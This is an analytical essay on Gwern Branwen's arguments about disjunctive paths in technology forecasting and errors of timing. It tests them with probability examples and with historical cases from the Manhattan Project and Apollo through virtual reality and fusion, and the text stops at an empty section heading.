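# Gwern's "Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths" and Errors of Timing

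## What does the essay argue?

"Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths", a short 2014 essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that when pessimistic forecasters see that one way of building a technology will not work, they wrongly conclude that nobody will ever build it. Gwern is the pseudonym of a researcher and writer who publishes long essays on his own website, on subjects from embryo selection to which products Google would close next. Patel (2024), in *Gwern Branwen*, interviewed him for a podcast and had a friend voice his answers to protect his anonymity.

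The essay is about whether a technology will arrive. Gwern's companion piece, *Timing Technology*, is about when it will arrive, and is much more pessimistic about what anyone can know.

Gwern's *‘forecasting’ directory* lists the essay under 2014, but he keeps revising what he has published. In *About This Website*, he describes his ideal as "stable long-term essays which improve over time". The current text mentions Mimblewimble, a cryptocurrency design that first appeared in 2016, so he added at least some of the examples later. This matters to anyone who wants to credit him with predicting something.

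### One broken step

Gwern's *Technology Forecasting* begins with how people picture the development of a technology. They treat the goal as conjunctive, meaning that engineers reach it only if every step in a series succeeds. In Gwern's notation, D depends on C1, C1 on B1, and B1 on A1. If A1 probably won't work, D seems unlikely to happen.

But A1 is only one way to perform its function. Engineers can try A2 or A3. They can approximate the step, do it by brute force, or arrange the system so that it needs the step less. They can also drop the step and reach D through a different system made of X1, Y1 and Z1. Gwern thinks most technological goals are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several paths is enough to reach them. A path is a particular way of reaching the goal, with its own steps and components. He compares research to breaking into a computer network. An intruder who can't get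 through the firewall can try the printer, or phone the secretary and pretend to be the chief executive.

A technology therefore needs only one path to succeed, but "to fail it must fail in all ways". A critic who rules out A1 has ruled out only one path. The paths he leaves out can only add to the technology's chance of success, so his estimate of that chance is too low. This follows logically, but it doesn't establish how much the missing paths add.

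Gwern likens the pessimist's mistake to functional fixedness, the failure to see that a familiar object can do an unfamiliar job. In Karl Duncker's standard test, the subject gets a candle, some matches and a box of thumbtacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table. Most people try to tack the candle to the wall or glue it there with melted wax. Few think of emptying the box, tacking it to the wall and standing the candle inside. About twice as many people find this answer when the experimenter gives them the box already empty. Gwern compares the pessimist to a subject who insists that a box is for holding things, and who may feel afterwards that the people who solved the puzzle cheated.

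This is a good account of how an expert can miss a workaround. But it makes the optimist's case look a little stronger than it is, because Duncker knew that his puzzle had a solution, while a forecaster looking at a blocked technology doesn't know whether a workaround exists.

Gwern does not think the critic's work is useless. If you are building a particular machine, every part of it has to function, and hunting for the part that won't is exactly the right thing to do. His complaint is that critics answer this engineering question and then present the result as a forecast. The critic wants to know whether this particular system could fail, and he stops at the first yes. The forecaster wants to know whether any system at all could succeed, so after each dead end he goes on looking. (He has the same complaint about people who find one stupid way to use a technology and declare the whole thing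 harmful.)

The contrast leaves out the time and money it takes to keep trying. Gwern frames the forecaster's task as saying whether D will happen within, say, ten years, and even if a workable path exists, people may not reach the end of it by then. The Manhattan and Apollo projects, which he holds up as models, could afford to try several paths at once, but developers of most technologies have to try them more or less one at a time.

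### How much do the alternatives add?

Gwern gives no worked probabilities for his general argument, but a simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a technology needs three steps, engineers know only one method for each, and each method has a 50% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the technology has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of arriving.

If the engineers instead have three methods for each step, each with an independent 50% chance of working, a step fails only when all three methods fail. That happens 12.5% of the time, so each step succeeds 87.5% of the time. The probability that all three steps succeed is 0.875³, or about 67%. The project is now more likely to succeed than fail, even though no single method has become more reliable.

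Alternatives often fail together because they aren't independent. Three designs for a display may all need the same chip, depend on the same funder, or run into the same fact of nature. Safety engineers worry about this because they rely on backup parts. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe multiple failures with a shared cause and warn that these can cancel the benefit of redundancy. Bäckström, He and colleagues point out that such failures violate the independence assumption in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to work out how a system might go wrong.

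In the example, suppose each step has a 30% chance of being impossible by any method, while each method's overall chance of working stays at 50%. If a step is possible, each method then works with probability 0.5/0.7, about 71%, and all three methods fail only about 2% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.977, about 68%, and all three steps succeed with probability 0.684³, about 32%.

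| Methods for each step | Shared risk | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 50% | 12.5% |
| Three | None | 87.5% | 67% |
| Ten | None | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Three | 30% chance that no method can work | 68% | 32% |
| Unlimited | 30% chance that no method can work | 70% | 34% |

If the risks are separate, each new method brings the technology closer to certainty, but a shared risk caps the probability at 34% no matter how many methods are added, as the last row shows. So two people could agree on the odds of every individual method and still disagree widely about the technology, because they disagree about how much the methods have in common.

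Gwern can reply that 32% is still more than twice the critic's 12.5%, so the critic's estimate was too low, as Gwern says. A step that nobody can perform also blocks only the designs that include it. If a completely different design also had a 32% chance and shared no risks with the first, the probability that at least one would work would be about 54%. But that is a strong assumption, since the two projects may need the same customers and the same money.

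### The danger in a long list of paths

A forecaster can also count the same chance several times. Three methods for each of three steps make 27 complete paths, each with a 12.5% chance of working. A forecaster who treated the 27 paths as independent would calculate a 97% chance that at least one works. The correct figure under the same assumptions is 67%, because the paths are combinations of only nine methods.

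Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that a critic can push a probability towards zero by multiplying enough stages together. An enthusiast can make the opposite error and push one towards certainty by listing enough paths, even if each path's chance is only slightly overestimated. Ten truly independent paths at 5% each give a 40% chance of success. At 10% each, a figure hardly anyone would bother to contest, the chance rises to 65%. In practice, few people do this calculation. They say that the case is disjunctive and rely on the length of the list to persuade.

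There is some evidence that lists do have this effect, and it bears directly on Gwern's advice to "make a strong effort to imagine all possible alternatives". The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years scoring experts' predictions, had some of them work through detailed scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities for the Canadian question added up to 1.0 before the exercise, as they should, but to an average of 1.58 after they had rated all the branches. Econlib (2006) adds that the exercise raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen.

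Tetlock's scenario exercise is awkward for Gwern because foxes did worst in it. Gwern describes pessimists as "hedgehog-like", a term that Tetlock took from Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and combine them. Foxes were the better forecasters in most of Tetlock's work, but they were also the most willing to look for other paths, and in this exercise doing so hurt their forecasts. Their probabilities added up to 2.09 on average, and Collins notes that even after they had adjusted them to add up to one, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

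The comparison with Tetlock's research calls for some caution. His questions were about politics and had mutually exclusive outcomes, so it was a mistake for the probabilities to total more than one. Several paths to a technology can all succeed, so their separate probabilities may properly add up to more than one. Still, the temptation seems to be the same. In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock said that scenarios can lead people to "attribute too much probability to too many possibilities".

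Other experiments support Gwern's claim that people underrate disjunctive events. In one, most subjects preferred a simple even-odds bet to a bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, though the seven tries win 52% of the time. But most subjects also overrated conjunctive events. Over the same even-odds bet, they preferred to bet on drawing seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red, which happens only 48% of the time. This suggests that someone who pictures a technology as a chain of fairly likely steps, and judges the chain by feel, would be too hopeful about it. Gwern's explanation of pessimism applies more narrowly, to people who focus on one weak step or explicitly multiply the steps' probabilities.

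In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people were quite insensitive to what had been left out of a fault tree, which is Gwern's point about omitted paths. But a branch also seemed more important to people when the researchers presented it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler generalised this second effect in *Support Theory* (1994): spelling out the parts of a hypothesis tends to raise people's probability for it, and spelling out the parts of the alternative tends to lower it. Later experimenters found exceptions, including lists of atypical parts that made the whole seem less likely.

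If a list raises people's estimates by reminding them of possibilities they had forgotten, the higher estimate is better and Gwern is right to ask for the list. But a list can also raise estimates merely by making familiar possibilities more vivid, in which case the increase is an illusion. The two effects probably feel the same to the person making the estimate.

Gwern offers a partial safeguard. He advises forecasters to break a technology down by function and count the ways of implementing each component. In the example above, this gives 67%, whereas counting whole paths gave 97%. Forecasters still have to look for shared risks separately, and the estimate will still be too high if they overestimate each method's chance of working.

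### When one objection is enough

Gwern accepts that some arguments from a single obstacle are sound. The clearest are those based on universal limits, since no method can achieve a goal that is thermodynamically or information-theoretically impossible. Even then, he wants people to check exactly what has been proved. A correct theorem may rule out a perfect method but allow an approximation that nobody could distinguish from it, or the theorem's hard cases may never come up in practice.

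His main example is cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He says a valid disproof would show that all the relevant information in the brain is gone within minutes or hours of death. An invalid one multiplies four guesses to get one in 10,000: a 10% chance that you die in a hospital, 10% that technicians preserve you within a few hours, 10% that Alcor, the cryonics organisation, doesn't go bankrupt, and 10% that doctors can regrow a healthy body. But people can die elsewhere and still reach the technicians, nobody knows how soon preservation has to happen, a bankrupt organisation need not thaw its patients, and a regrown body isn't the only outcome worth having.

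The chain is something of a caricature, and Gwern is right about each of its steps. But a shorter chain with broader steps survives his criticism. Someone has to preserve the brain well enough, someone has to keep it cold for as long as it takes, and someone has to be able and willing to revive the patient. Each of these might happen in several ways, but cryonics needs all three. The structure is the same as in the three-step example, so multiplying the probabilities is legitimate as long as each one covers all the ways of completing that step. If the information does survive death, that removes only one objection, and the other two steps are as uncertain as before.

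Gwern describes a middle case between universal limits and fields with many open paths. In this case, which he calls "quasi-conjunctive", every available path depends on one very difficult step, a bottleneck with no good substitute. His example is iterated embryo selection, a proposal to select embryos over many generations in the laboratory. It needs fine control over turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back, and he thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for that. This concession is his best answer to the objection about shared risks, since a 30% chance that no method can work is just a 30% chance of such a bottleneck. It also weakens his argument a fair amount, because forecasters must then establish case by case whether a goal is disjunctive, and they often won't know until people have tried.

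### Six questions for a forecaster

Gwern ends with questions to ask about any technology. In substance they are these:

1. Does a powerful theory, such as thermodynamics, evolution or economics, set hard limits on the system as a whole?
2. How many ways are there to implement each component, and is any step a serious bottleneck that nobody can get around, redefine or overcome by brute force?
3. Do past improvements follow a linear or exponential trend, and where does it lead in 20 years? If it is exponential, is it really a stack of S-shaped curves, with a new method taking over as each old one levels off?
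4. Will costs fall as producers gain experience, and how much new demand would the lower prices create? (At his illustrative rate of 5% for each doubling of cumulative production, ten doublings would cut the cost by about 40%.) Do any inputs, such as data, simply accumulate?
5. Does the technology gain from cheaper computing, can software or statistics replace expensive hardware or people, and can developers run parts of it in parallel?
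6. How able are the people who have already tried to optimise it, and how much slack is left?

Only the first two questions are about paths. The rest are about how fast things improve, so it is odd that none of them requires a date. Gwern mentions timing only in a parenthesis in the third question, where he calls 20 years, "in the grand scheme of things, a minor error of timing". That tolerance is reasonable when the question is whether something will ever exist. It also makes his position easier to defend, because every extra decade gives more paths a chance to work, and a forecast with no deadline can't be proved wrong by any particular date. The list has no question about how often technologies that looked equally promising never arrived, which is the figure a forecaster would most want as a check on the optimism the other questions encourage.

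## Do the essay's examples support it?

The two biggest examples in Gwern's essay are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. He says that any of several difficult methods could have achieved each project's goal, that the managers had the money to pursue several at once, and that at least one worked. This is roughly right about the Manhattan Project, with one large complication, and mostly wrong about Apollo.

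### The Manhattan Project

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, and both were very hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium, and engineers have to separate it from the rest by exploiting a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium has to come from a nuclear reactor, which physicists then called a pile.

By May 1942 the scientists in charge had three ways of separating uranium, as well as the plutonium pile. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier that lighter molecules cross more easily, the centrifuge spun the gas, and the electromagnetic method sent charged particles through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), they couldn't tell which of the four was most promising, so they recommended moving them all towards full production. *The strategy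 of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle 2011) quotes James Conant, one of the leaders, warning that dropping some methods might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

This is just what Gwern describes, but it didn't last long. In November 1942 the leaders cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking its parts. (Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, so the method was sound but too slow for the war.) The project was also studying four ways to cool the pile. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalls in a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success* that he and a colleague cut the four to one in an afternoon, then changed their minds within three months. Even in wartime, Groves couldn't try everything. According to Lenfle, economists at the RAND Corporation later concluded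 that the benefit of adding parallel trials falls off quickly after the third or fourth.

The history of the uranium plants complicates this example. By the spring of 1944, none of the methods was enriching uranium well enough. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. The leaders had passed over this process earlier because it looked less promising. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant.

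According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion then raised the share of uranium-235 to at most 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it further, eventually to 23%, and the electromagnetic plant took it as high as 90%. In Gwern's notation, A1, A2 and A3 had become A1, B1 and C1. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb, 1942-1944* concludes that it took all three plants to make enough uranium for the war's one uranium bomb. It also says that managers had already cut gaseous diffusion back to a feeder for the electromagnetic plant in the summer of 1943, so Lenfle's picture of a pure race until mid-1944 is slightly oversimplified.

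The uranium bomb was conjunctive only in the sense that the engineers needed the methods in combination to have it by August 1945. With more time, one good method would have been enough. Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* gives an estimate that the thermal diffusion plant brought the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb forward by only a week, and after the war gaseous diffusion did all the enrichment without the electromagnetic plant. So whether a set of methods counts as alternatives can depend on the deadline, which Gwern's account of the project leaves out.

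The bomb's design supports Gwern's argument better, because the project lost one path to a bomb and succeeded by two others. Los Alamos first planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 it found that the first plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission at five times the rate of earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would set off the reaction too early and fizzle. But Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. He reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks, and the design worked in the Trinity test of July 1945. The gun design also worked, with uranium, at Hiroshima.

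All of these paths still had prerequisites in common. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) sets out the bomb's prerequisites as a tree. Four methods of separating isotopes share one branch, but every path depends on fission, the chain reaction and a major political commitment. If a splitting uranium atom had released too few neutrons to keep a reaction going, no number of separation plants would have helped. In the terms of the earlier example, there was a real chance that no method could work, and physicists had to settle the question by experiment.

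The parallel paths mainly made the project faster. It spent about $2.2 billion, and Lenfle thinks that without the urgency its managers would have done more basic research first and not had a bomb for years. In December 1942 the science administrator Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945. His forecast was remarkable, since it was off by about two weeks, but he was also one of the people spending the money to make it come true.

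### Apollo

NASA had three ways of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, which NASA's *60 years ago* describes:

- **Direct ascent:** land one large spacecraft on the Moon and fly it home. This needed a new rocket, Nova, with nearly twice the thrust of the Saturn V.
- **Earth-orbit rendezvous:** launch that large spacecraft in parts on several smaller rockets and assemble it in orbit around the Earth.
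- **Lunar-orbit rendezvous:** leave the main ship in orbit around the Moon and send down a small lander, which has to meet the ship again afterwards.

Many engineers disliked the third plan at first, because a failed rendezvous would strand the crew 240,000 miles from Earth. NASA engineer John Houbolt campaigned for it so persistently that he bypassed his managers and wrote to the agency's associate administrator.

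Gwern is right that the goal of a Moon landing was disjunctive. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that NASA's comparison of the plans found no significant technical problem with any of them, and concluded that engineers could make any of them work given enough time and money. But NASA studied the plans for about a year, chose lunar-orbit rendezvous in July 1962, and built only that one, rather than pursuing them in parallel. It promised only further studies of a backup. Money also mattered, since the chosen plan looked almost $1.5 billion cheaper than the others, as well as six to eight months faster. D. Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, told Congress that he hadn't really been able to manage Apollo until NASA made this decision.

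Apollo did use parallel development for some components. The lander needed a descent engine whose thrust the crew could vary, which was new for a crewed spacecraft. NASA had one company, Rocketdyne, control the thrust by injecting helium into the fuel, while a rival, Space Technology Laboratories, used valves and an injector that worked rather like a shower head. NASA's planners expected one design to fail quickly, but according to *Chariots for Apollo*, both were still doing well after a year and a half. The lander's main contractor chose Rocketdyne in January 1965, and NASA overruled it thirteen days later. But when the lander's small steering engines began exploding in tests, NASA refused to pay for a second supplier, and the existing supplier fixed the problem.

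So the managers pursued several options where they were least sure, and committed to one elsewhere. Once they had committed, the mission was conjunctive, because the Saturn V, the lander and the rendezvous all had to work. The Soviet Union also planned to use lunar-orbit rendezvous, but never landed anyone because its N-1 rocket kept failing. Soviet engineers, like the Americans, had other possible routes to the Moon, but they couldn't switch in time.

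### Flight, light bulbs and computers

Gwern says that a critic could have shown that the Montgolfier or Wright brothers' methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but would have been wrong to conclude that people couldn't fly. He lists ways people have since found to fly, including hot air, propellers, jets, rockets and helicopters. The logic is sound, but he made the list with hindsight. When the Wrights flew in 1903, jet engines and practical helicopters didn't exist, and powered aeroplanes of any design needed a light engine and a means of control. The Montgolfiers had sent people up in a balloon 120 years earlier, so "human flight" arrived in 1783 or 1903 depending on what one wanted it for. A forecaster who can choose the broadest version of the goal afterwards will nearly always find that some path reached it.

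Thomas Edison's light bulb is a purer case of trying things until one works. He and his assistants tested many materials for the filament, and could learn little about one from the failure of another. But earlier inventors had also tried carbon filaments, which burned out quickly because too much air remained in the bulb. Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump, invented in 1865, made a much better vacuum possible, and within about fifteen years both Edison and Joseph Swan in England had working carbon lamps. Edison's persistence mattered, but all the filaments also needed a good vacuum, which earlier inventors lacked.

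Gwern uses computers to suggest that exponential growth often comes from a series of technologies, each replacing the last. Early machines such as ENIAC, completed in 1945, used thousands of vacuum tubes, and someone could have argued correctly that engineers would soon be unable to shrink the tubes much further. Computers kept improving because transistors replaced the tubes. Each technology follows an S-curve (or sigmoid), improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off near a limit. Suppose that each new technology has a limit ten times higher than the last, and that a new one takes over every ten years. Performance then grows about tenfold per decade, and the series of S-curves looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

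This shows why proving that vacuum tubes have a limit doesn't prove that computing has one, but it doesn't show that the next curve will arrive on time, or at all. If the successor in the example comes fifteen years late, performance stays flat for fifteen years. Passenger aircraft got faster for decades as jets replaced propellers, and a forecaster in 1965 could reasonably have expected supersonic airliners to come next. Concorde flew, but it retired in 2003, and most passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

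### The bet on synthetic genomes

Some of Gwern's examples were still undecided when he wrote, and these are a fairer test because he couldn't choose them for how they turned out. In one of them, he compares two ways of producing a human genome with a very large number of chosen genetic variants, and expects genome synthesis to arrive before iterated embryo selection.

In iterated embryo selection, technicians would read the DNA of a batch of embryos, choose the best for some trait, and turn its stem cells into eggs or sperm. They would combine these with sex cells from other chosen embryos and start again. A generation might take months instead of decades, since nobody has to be born and grow up. But every round depends on turning stem cells into working eggs or sperm, and Gwern calls the technique conjunctive because of this bottleneck.

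In genome synthesis, someone chooses the whole sequence in advance instead of breeding for it. Machines make short strands of DNA to match the sequence, and biologists join these into longer pieces and finally into chromosomes. Gwern calls this disjunctive because there are many methods of making and joining DNA, and he expects competition among them to bring the price down to a few million dollars per genome. He says it "progresses like a metronome" because when one method is blocked, work can switch to another.

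His model is genome sequencing, the reading of DNA, where the pattern has held up very well. In *迄今最全质量最高的人类基因组序列构建完成*, a Chinese news report on the most complete human genome yet, Zhang Mengran (2026) puts the cost of the first human genome, finished in 2003, at the equivalent of about $5 billion, and that of a far more complete personal genome today at about $5,000, a millionfold fall. Writing DNA has moved much more slowly. In January 2025 an international consortium finished the last of the synthetic chromosomes for baker's yeast, after more than ten years of work. The yeast chromosomes total about 12 million letters, and a single set of human chromosomes is roughly 250 times as long. A British project that began in 2025, with £10 million from the Wellcome Trust, set out to develop the tools for writing a human genome and aimed first at a single chromosome.

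By the end of 2025 neither technique had worked in humans, so the bet was still open. Iterated embryo selection had shown promise in animals, since Japanese researchers had produced healthy mice in 2016 from eggs grown entirely from stem cells. Nobody had done the same with human cells. But in 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different method. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and induced it to discard half its chromosomes. The resulting embryos had the wrong chromosomes, and needing donated eggs would be awkward over many rounds of selection. Still, the method was a second way around a step that Gwern thought could be bypassed in only one way.

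Genome synthesis is less disjunctive than Gwern suggests. The alternatives are mostly different ways to make DNA. After that, someone has to assemble chromosomes of up to about 250 million letters, move them into a cell without breaking them, and reproduce the chemical marks that eggs and sperm normally carry and that an embryo needs to develop. Competition among DNA manufacturers doesn't help with these steps. Gwern may still be right, but he seems to have labeled the two techniques by counting the options at the most familiar step of genome synthesis and the hardest step of the other.

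### Genetic prediction, Bitcoin and self-driving cars

Both techniques also depend on knowing which variants to choose, which researchers learn mostly from genome-wide association studies. These compare the DNA of very many people to find variants associated with a trait. Critics had called the method a failure because the variants it found explained so little. Gwern expected its predictions to improve as data accumulated, and he was right. For height, the variants found in a 2010 study explained about 10% of the variation between people. A 2022 study with data on 5.4 million people raised this to about 40% among those of European ancestry, though much less among others. Forking paths had little to do with this success, since researchers mostly kept to one method and used more data. Gwern's fourth question to forecasters, about inputs that accumulate, covers this kind of progress.

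For Bitcoin, the answer depends on whether one was forecasting Bitcoin itself or cryptocurrency in general. The network adopted several of the improvements Gwern names, including SegWit in 2017 and Schnorr signatures in 2021. But its main ledger still handles only a handful of transactions per second, and its users are still pseudonymous rather than anonymous. People can make faster payments on a separate network built on top of Bitcoin, or get more privacy from other currencies, such as Monero. So cryptocurrency got around the obstacles, but Bitcoin itself mostly did not. Gwern says that the answer here "should be easy", but that is true only if it doesn't matter which system solves the problem.

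He also asks how many kinds of sensors self-driving cars could use to become as safe as human drivers. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, combines cameras, radar and lasers in its cars. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. This counts in Gwern's favour, since many people had said it couldn't happen. But the main difficulty was the software rather than the choice of sensors. Every design needed software that could cope with rare and confusing situations, which helps to explain why the cars came years later than many companies had promised.

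### The missing failures

Gwern drew his finished examples almost entirely from technologies that worked, which is a problem even if he describes them accurately. Readers of the online forum LessWrong had a similar dispute in 2020. Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same few stories to show how badly experts can misjudge a new technology. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird (2020) agreed with much of their conclusion but found the stories to be weaker evidence than they seemed.

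In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and according to Ord, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Aird pointed out that Rutherford's remark had irritated Szilard into looking for a way, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it seems. One commenter replied that this makes the problem worse for forecasters, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his own dismissal would help to prove him wrong. The reply seems right. The case also supports Gwern's argument better than most of the examples he chose. Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with particles such as protons was a hopeless source of power, but he was wrong to dismiss atomic energy altogether, since Szilard's idea was to use neutrons.

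In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he said he meant ten per cent, and in December 1942 he ran the first one. Aird argued that this may not have been a bad forecast, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. A commenter objected that Fermi had still thought the reaction probably impossible about four years before he produced it, which shows how much he didn't know. Both points can be true, but either way Fermi didn't make the mistake that Gwern describes, because his doubt was about whether splitting uranium releases enough neutrons, and every path depended on that.

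The story about Wilbur Wright has the weakest evidence. In a 1908 speech, Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men wouldn't fly for fifty years. As Aird says, Wright may have embellished the story, or he may just have been having a bad day in 1901.

Aird's more important objection is about how the stories were found. Writers who look for famous mistakes will find four whether experts are wrong 1% or 99% of the time. A commenter replied that even hand-picked cases set a minimum, since the rate is at least 2% if two of the hundred most important inventions surprised nearly everyone. That's fair, but a minimum of 2% is far too low to support Gwern's claim that this is one of the most common errors in forecasting.

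A better test would start with goals that seemed at the time to have many paths, then count how many were achieved. One candidate is nuclear-powered aircraft. According to Wikipedia, the US Army Air Forces took over the Manhattan Project's thermal diffusion plant in 1946 for a project to build them. Two companies developed rival reactor designs, and the government spent about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Both designs needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and by then long-range missiles could do much of what the air force had wanted the aircraft for. Having another path to its larger goal gave the military a reason to abandon this one. So the same variety of paths that makes a broad goal more likely to be reached can make any particular technology less likely to succeed.

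Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atoms, is the hardest case for Gwern's argument. Governments have funded research since the 1950s, and physicists have tried several kinds of magnetic container as well as powerful lasers, but nobody has built a fusion power station. In December 2022 an American laser experiment released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The leading designs share some of their worst problems, because most would burn the same fuel, need to breed part of it themselves, and have to survive the same bombardment by neutrons.

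None of this proves that fusion will fail, and it doesn't weaken Gwern's argument about whether fusion will ever work. But he also offers his questions as a guide to what will happen in ten or twenty years. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Anyone who repeated his forecast in 1975 and again in 1995, and meant a working power station, would have been wrong both times, despite having more promising designs to cite each time.

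## Why can a forecast be right about what is coming and wrong about when?

Bhabha may yet prove right about fusion and wrong only about the date. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology*, first drafted in 2012, that good technology forecasts usually fail in this way. *Technology Forecasting* calls an error of 20 years minor, but *Timing Technology* is mostly about people who start companies, and a founder who is even three years early can go bankrupt.

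Gwern starts from *The Media Lab*, a 1988 book by the technology writer Stewart Brand about a research laboratory at MIT and what its members expected to come of their projects. Reading it decades later, Gwern found technologies throughout the book that had become part of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s, including broadband and pocket computers. He also noticed that few of the people in it had become rich. Someone would be right about a product that everyone else thought insane but wrong about the timing by a few years, and a person Brand never mentions would make the money.

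Gwern's judgment of the lab's predictions is an impression from reading. He doesn't list them or say what share came true, and things that are now familiar are easier to notice than things that never happened. His standard is also generous, because any prediction that hasn't come true can always be called early.

### Why the date is hard to guess

Gwern thinks the idea for a technology is often obvious long before anyone can build it. Once people had computers, it took little imagination to want one that fitted in a pocket. But making one that works depends on prerequisites such as good batteries and displays, which other industries develop for their own reasons. The reward for success is so large that somebody is nearly always trying. Most fail, but one happens to try when the prerequisites are in place, and afterwards looks like a visionary.

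Pets.com, which sold pet food online, raised about $300 million, but its shares fell to roughly zero after the dot-com boom. Chewy, which runs much the same business, went public in 2019 and was worth about $30 billion by mid-2021. The company General Magic was already planning small networked touchscreen devices around 1989, but smartphones took off only in the 2000s, and Apple and Google made most of the profit.

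People can also misread why an early attempt failed. Videophones were shown at the 1964 New York World's Fair but did not catch on. Critics said this was because nobody wants to put on make-up before answering the phone. In 2012 Gwern watched his aunt video-call her daughter on an iPhone. It seems people had wanted videophones all along, and the early ones weren't good enough.

Even certainty about the outcome may not be worth much to an investor. He notes that there were 272 car companies in 1909 and that three came to dominate the industry, two of which later went bankrupt.

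### Virtual reality

Gwern's fullest example is virtual reality. People had the idea by the 1950s, and companies and governments spent heavily on it in the 1980s and 1990s. Jaron Lanier, a VR pioneer, said in an interview Gwern quotes that attempts to make a consumer headset had probably cost more, after inflation, than Facebook paid for the headset company Oculus in 2014, which was over $2 billion. Lanier blamed the cost of components, especially sensors, displays and batteries. Early systems also needed magnetic, ultrasonic or optical equipment outside the headset to track the user's head. Later ones could do it with a camera on the headset and a lot of cheap computation.

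No virtual reality laboratory could have solved these problems alone, however large its budget. The small, sharp screens came from decades of progress in electronics and from manufacturing billions of smartphones.

Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, says instead that someone could have built his headset, the Rift, in the second half of 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in mid-2008 for about $500, and that nobody did because nobody was paying attention. Gwern quotes this approvingly, but if hopeful founders are always trying ideas like this one, as he argues, it shouldn't have gone unused for several years.

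One reader of the essay, who had tried to design a very similar headset in 2011, said that Luckey's claim was untrue. The screens available then had a resolution of around 720 by 480, which wasn't quite enough, and the reader gave up after a long struggle with lenses and mirrors. A year later, much sharper screens were standard. The reader said the mistake was judging the screens as they were and overlooking how fast they were improving.

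Another reader, who referred to the Rift's developers as "we", replied that Luckey probably meant the first kit for software developers. That kit had a slow screen and a usable resolution of less than 600 by 600 pixels per eye. Someone could plausibly have made one in 2008, and it would have been good enough to show that virtual reality games were worth having. A headset comfortable enough for ordinary customers needed faster, sharper screens and better tracking, which nobody could have delivered in 2008. Still, an earlier kit might have brought the 2016 consumer launch forward by a few years.

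I find no way to read this exchange on which there was a single ripe time.

Virtual reality was ready to demonstrate some years before it was ready to sell as a product. Luckey made his fortune between those two points, two years before the consumer launch. Headsets have since sold in the millions, but most people still don't own one, so a sceptic could say that it is still early for virtual reality as its pioneers imagined it.

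### A model of the first ready path

A simple model, which neither essay contains, connects the two arguments. Each path to a technology is ready when its last prerequisite arrives, and the technology arrives when the first path is ready. If three paths become ready at times R₁, R₂ and R₃, the technology arrives at T = min(R₁, R₂, R₃).

Suppose the three paths are independent and each has an exponentially distributed wait averaging 30 years, so a path that isn't ready yet has the same chance of becoming ready in the next year, however long people have waited. The probability that one path is still not ready after t years is e^(−t/30). The probability that none of the three is ready is the cube of this, or e^(−t/10). The first path is therefore ready after 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years.

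With one path, the technology has a 49% chance of arriving within 20 years, and with three it has an 86% chance, so the disjunctive argument holds here too. But the date is still very uncertain. With three paths, the technology has a 5% chance of arriving in the first six months and a 5% chance of taking more than 30 years. Ten paths would cut both the average wait and the standard deviation to three years, so the typical error would be smaller in years but just as large relative to the wait.

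If all the paths depend on one shared component, extra paths save little time. Suppose this component takes 30 years on average, and each path also needs its own part, which is developed at the same time and takes five years on average. One path is then ready after 30.7 years on average, and the first of three after 30.1. Virtual reality was roughly like this, since every design for a cheap headset needed a good small screen.

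The exponential assumption is harsh because it means that nothing anyone observes while waiting helps to predict the date. Phone screens, however, were improving on a trend that anyone could have plotted, so the reader who gave up in 2011 could in principle have seen that the wait was nearly over.

### Michie's poll

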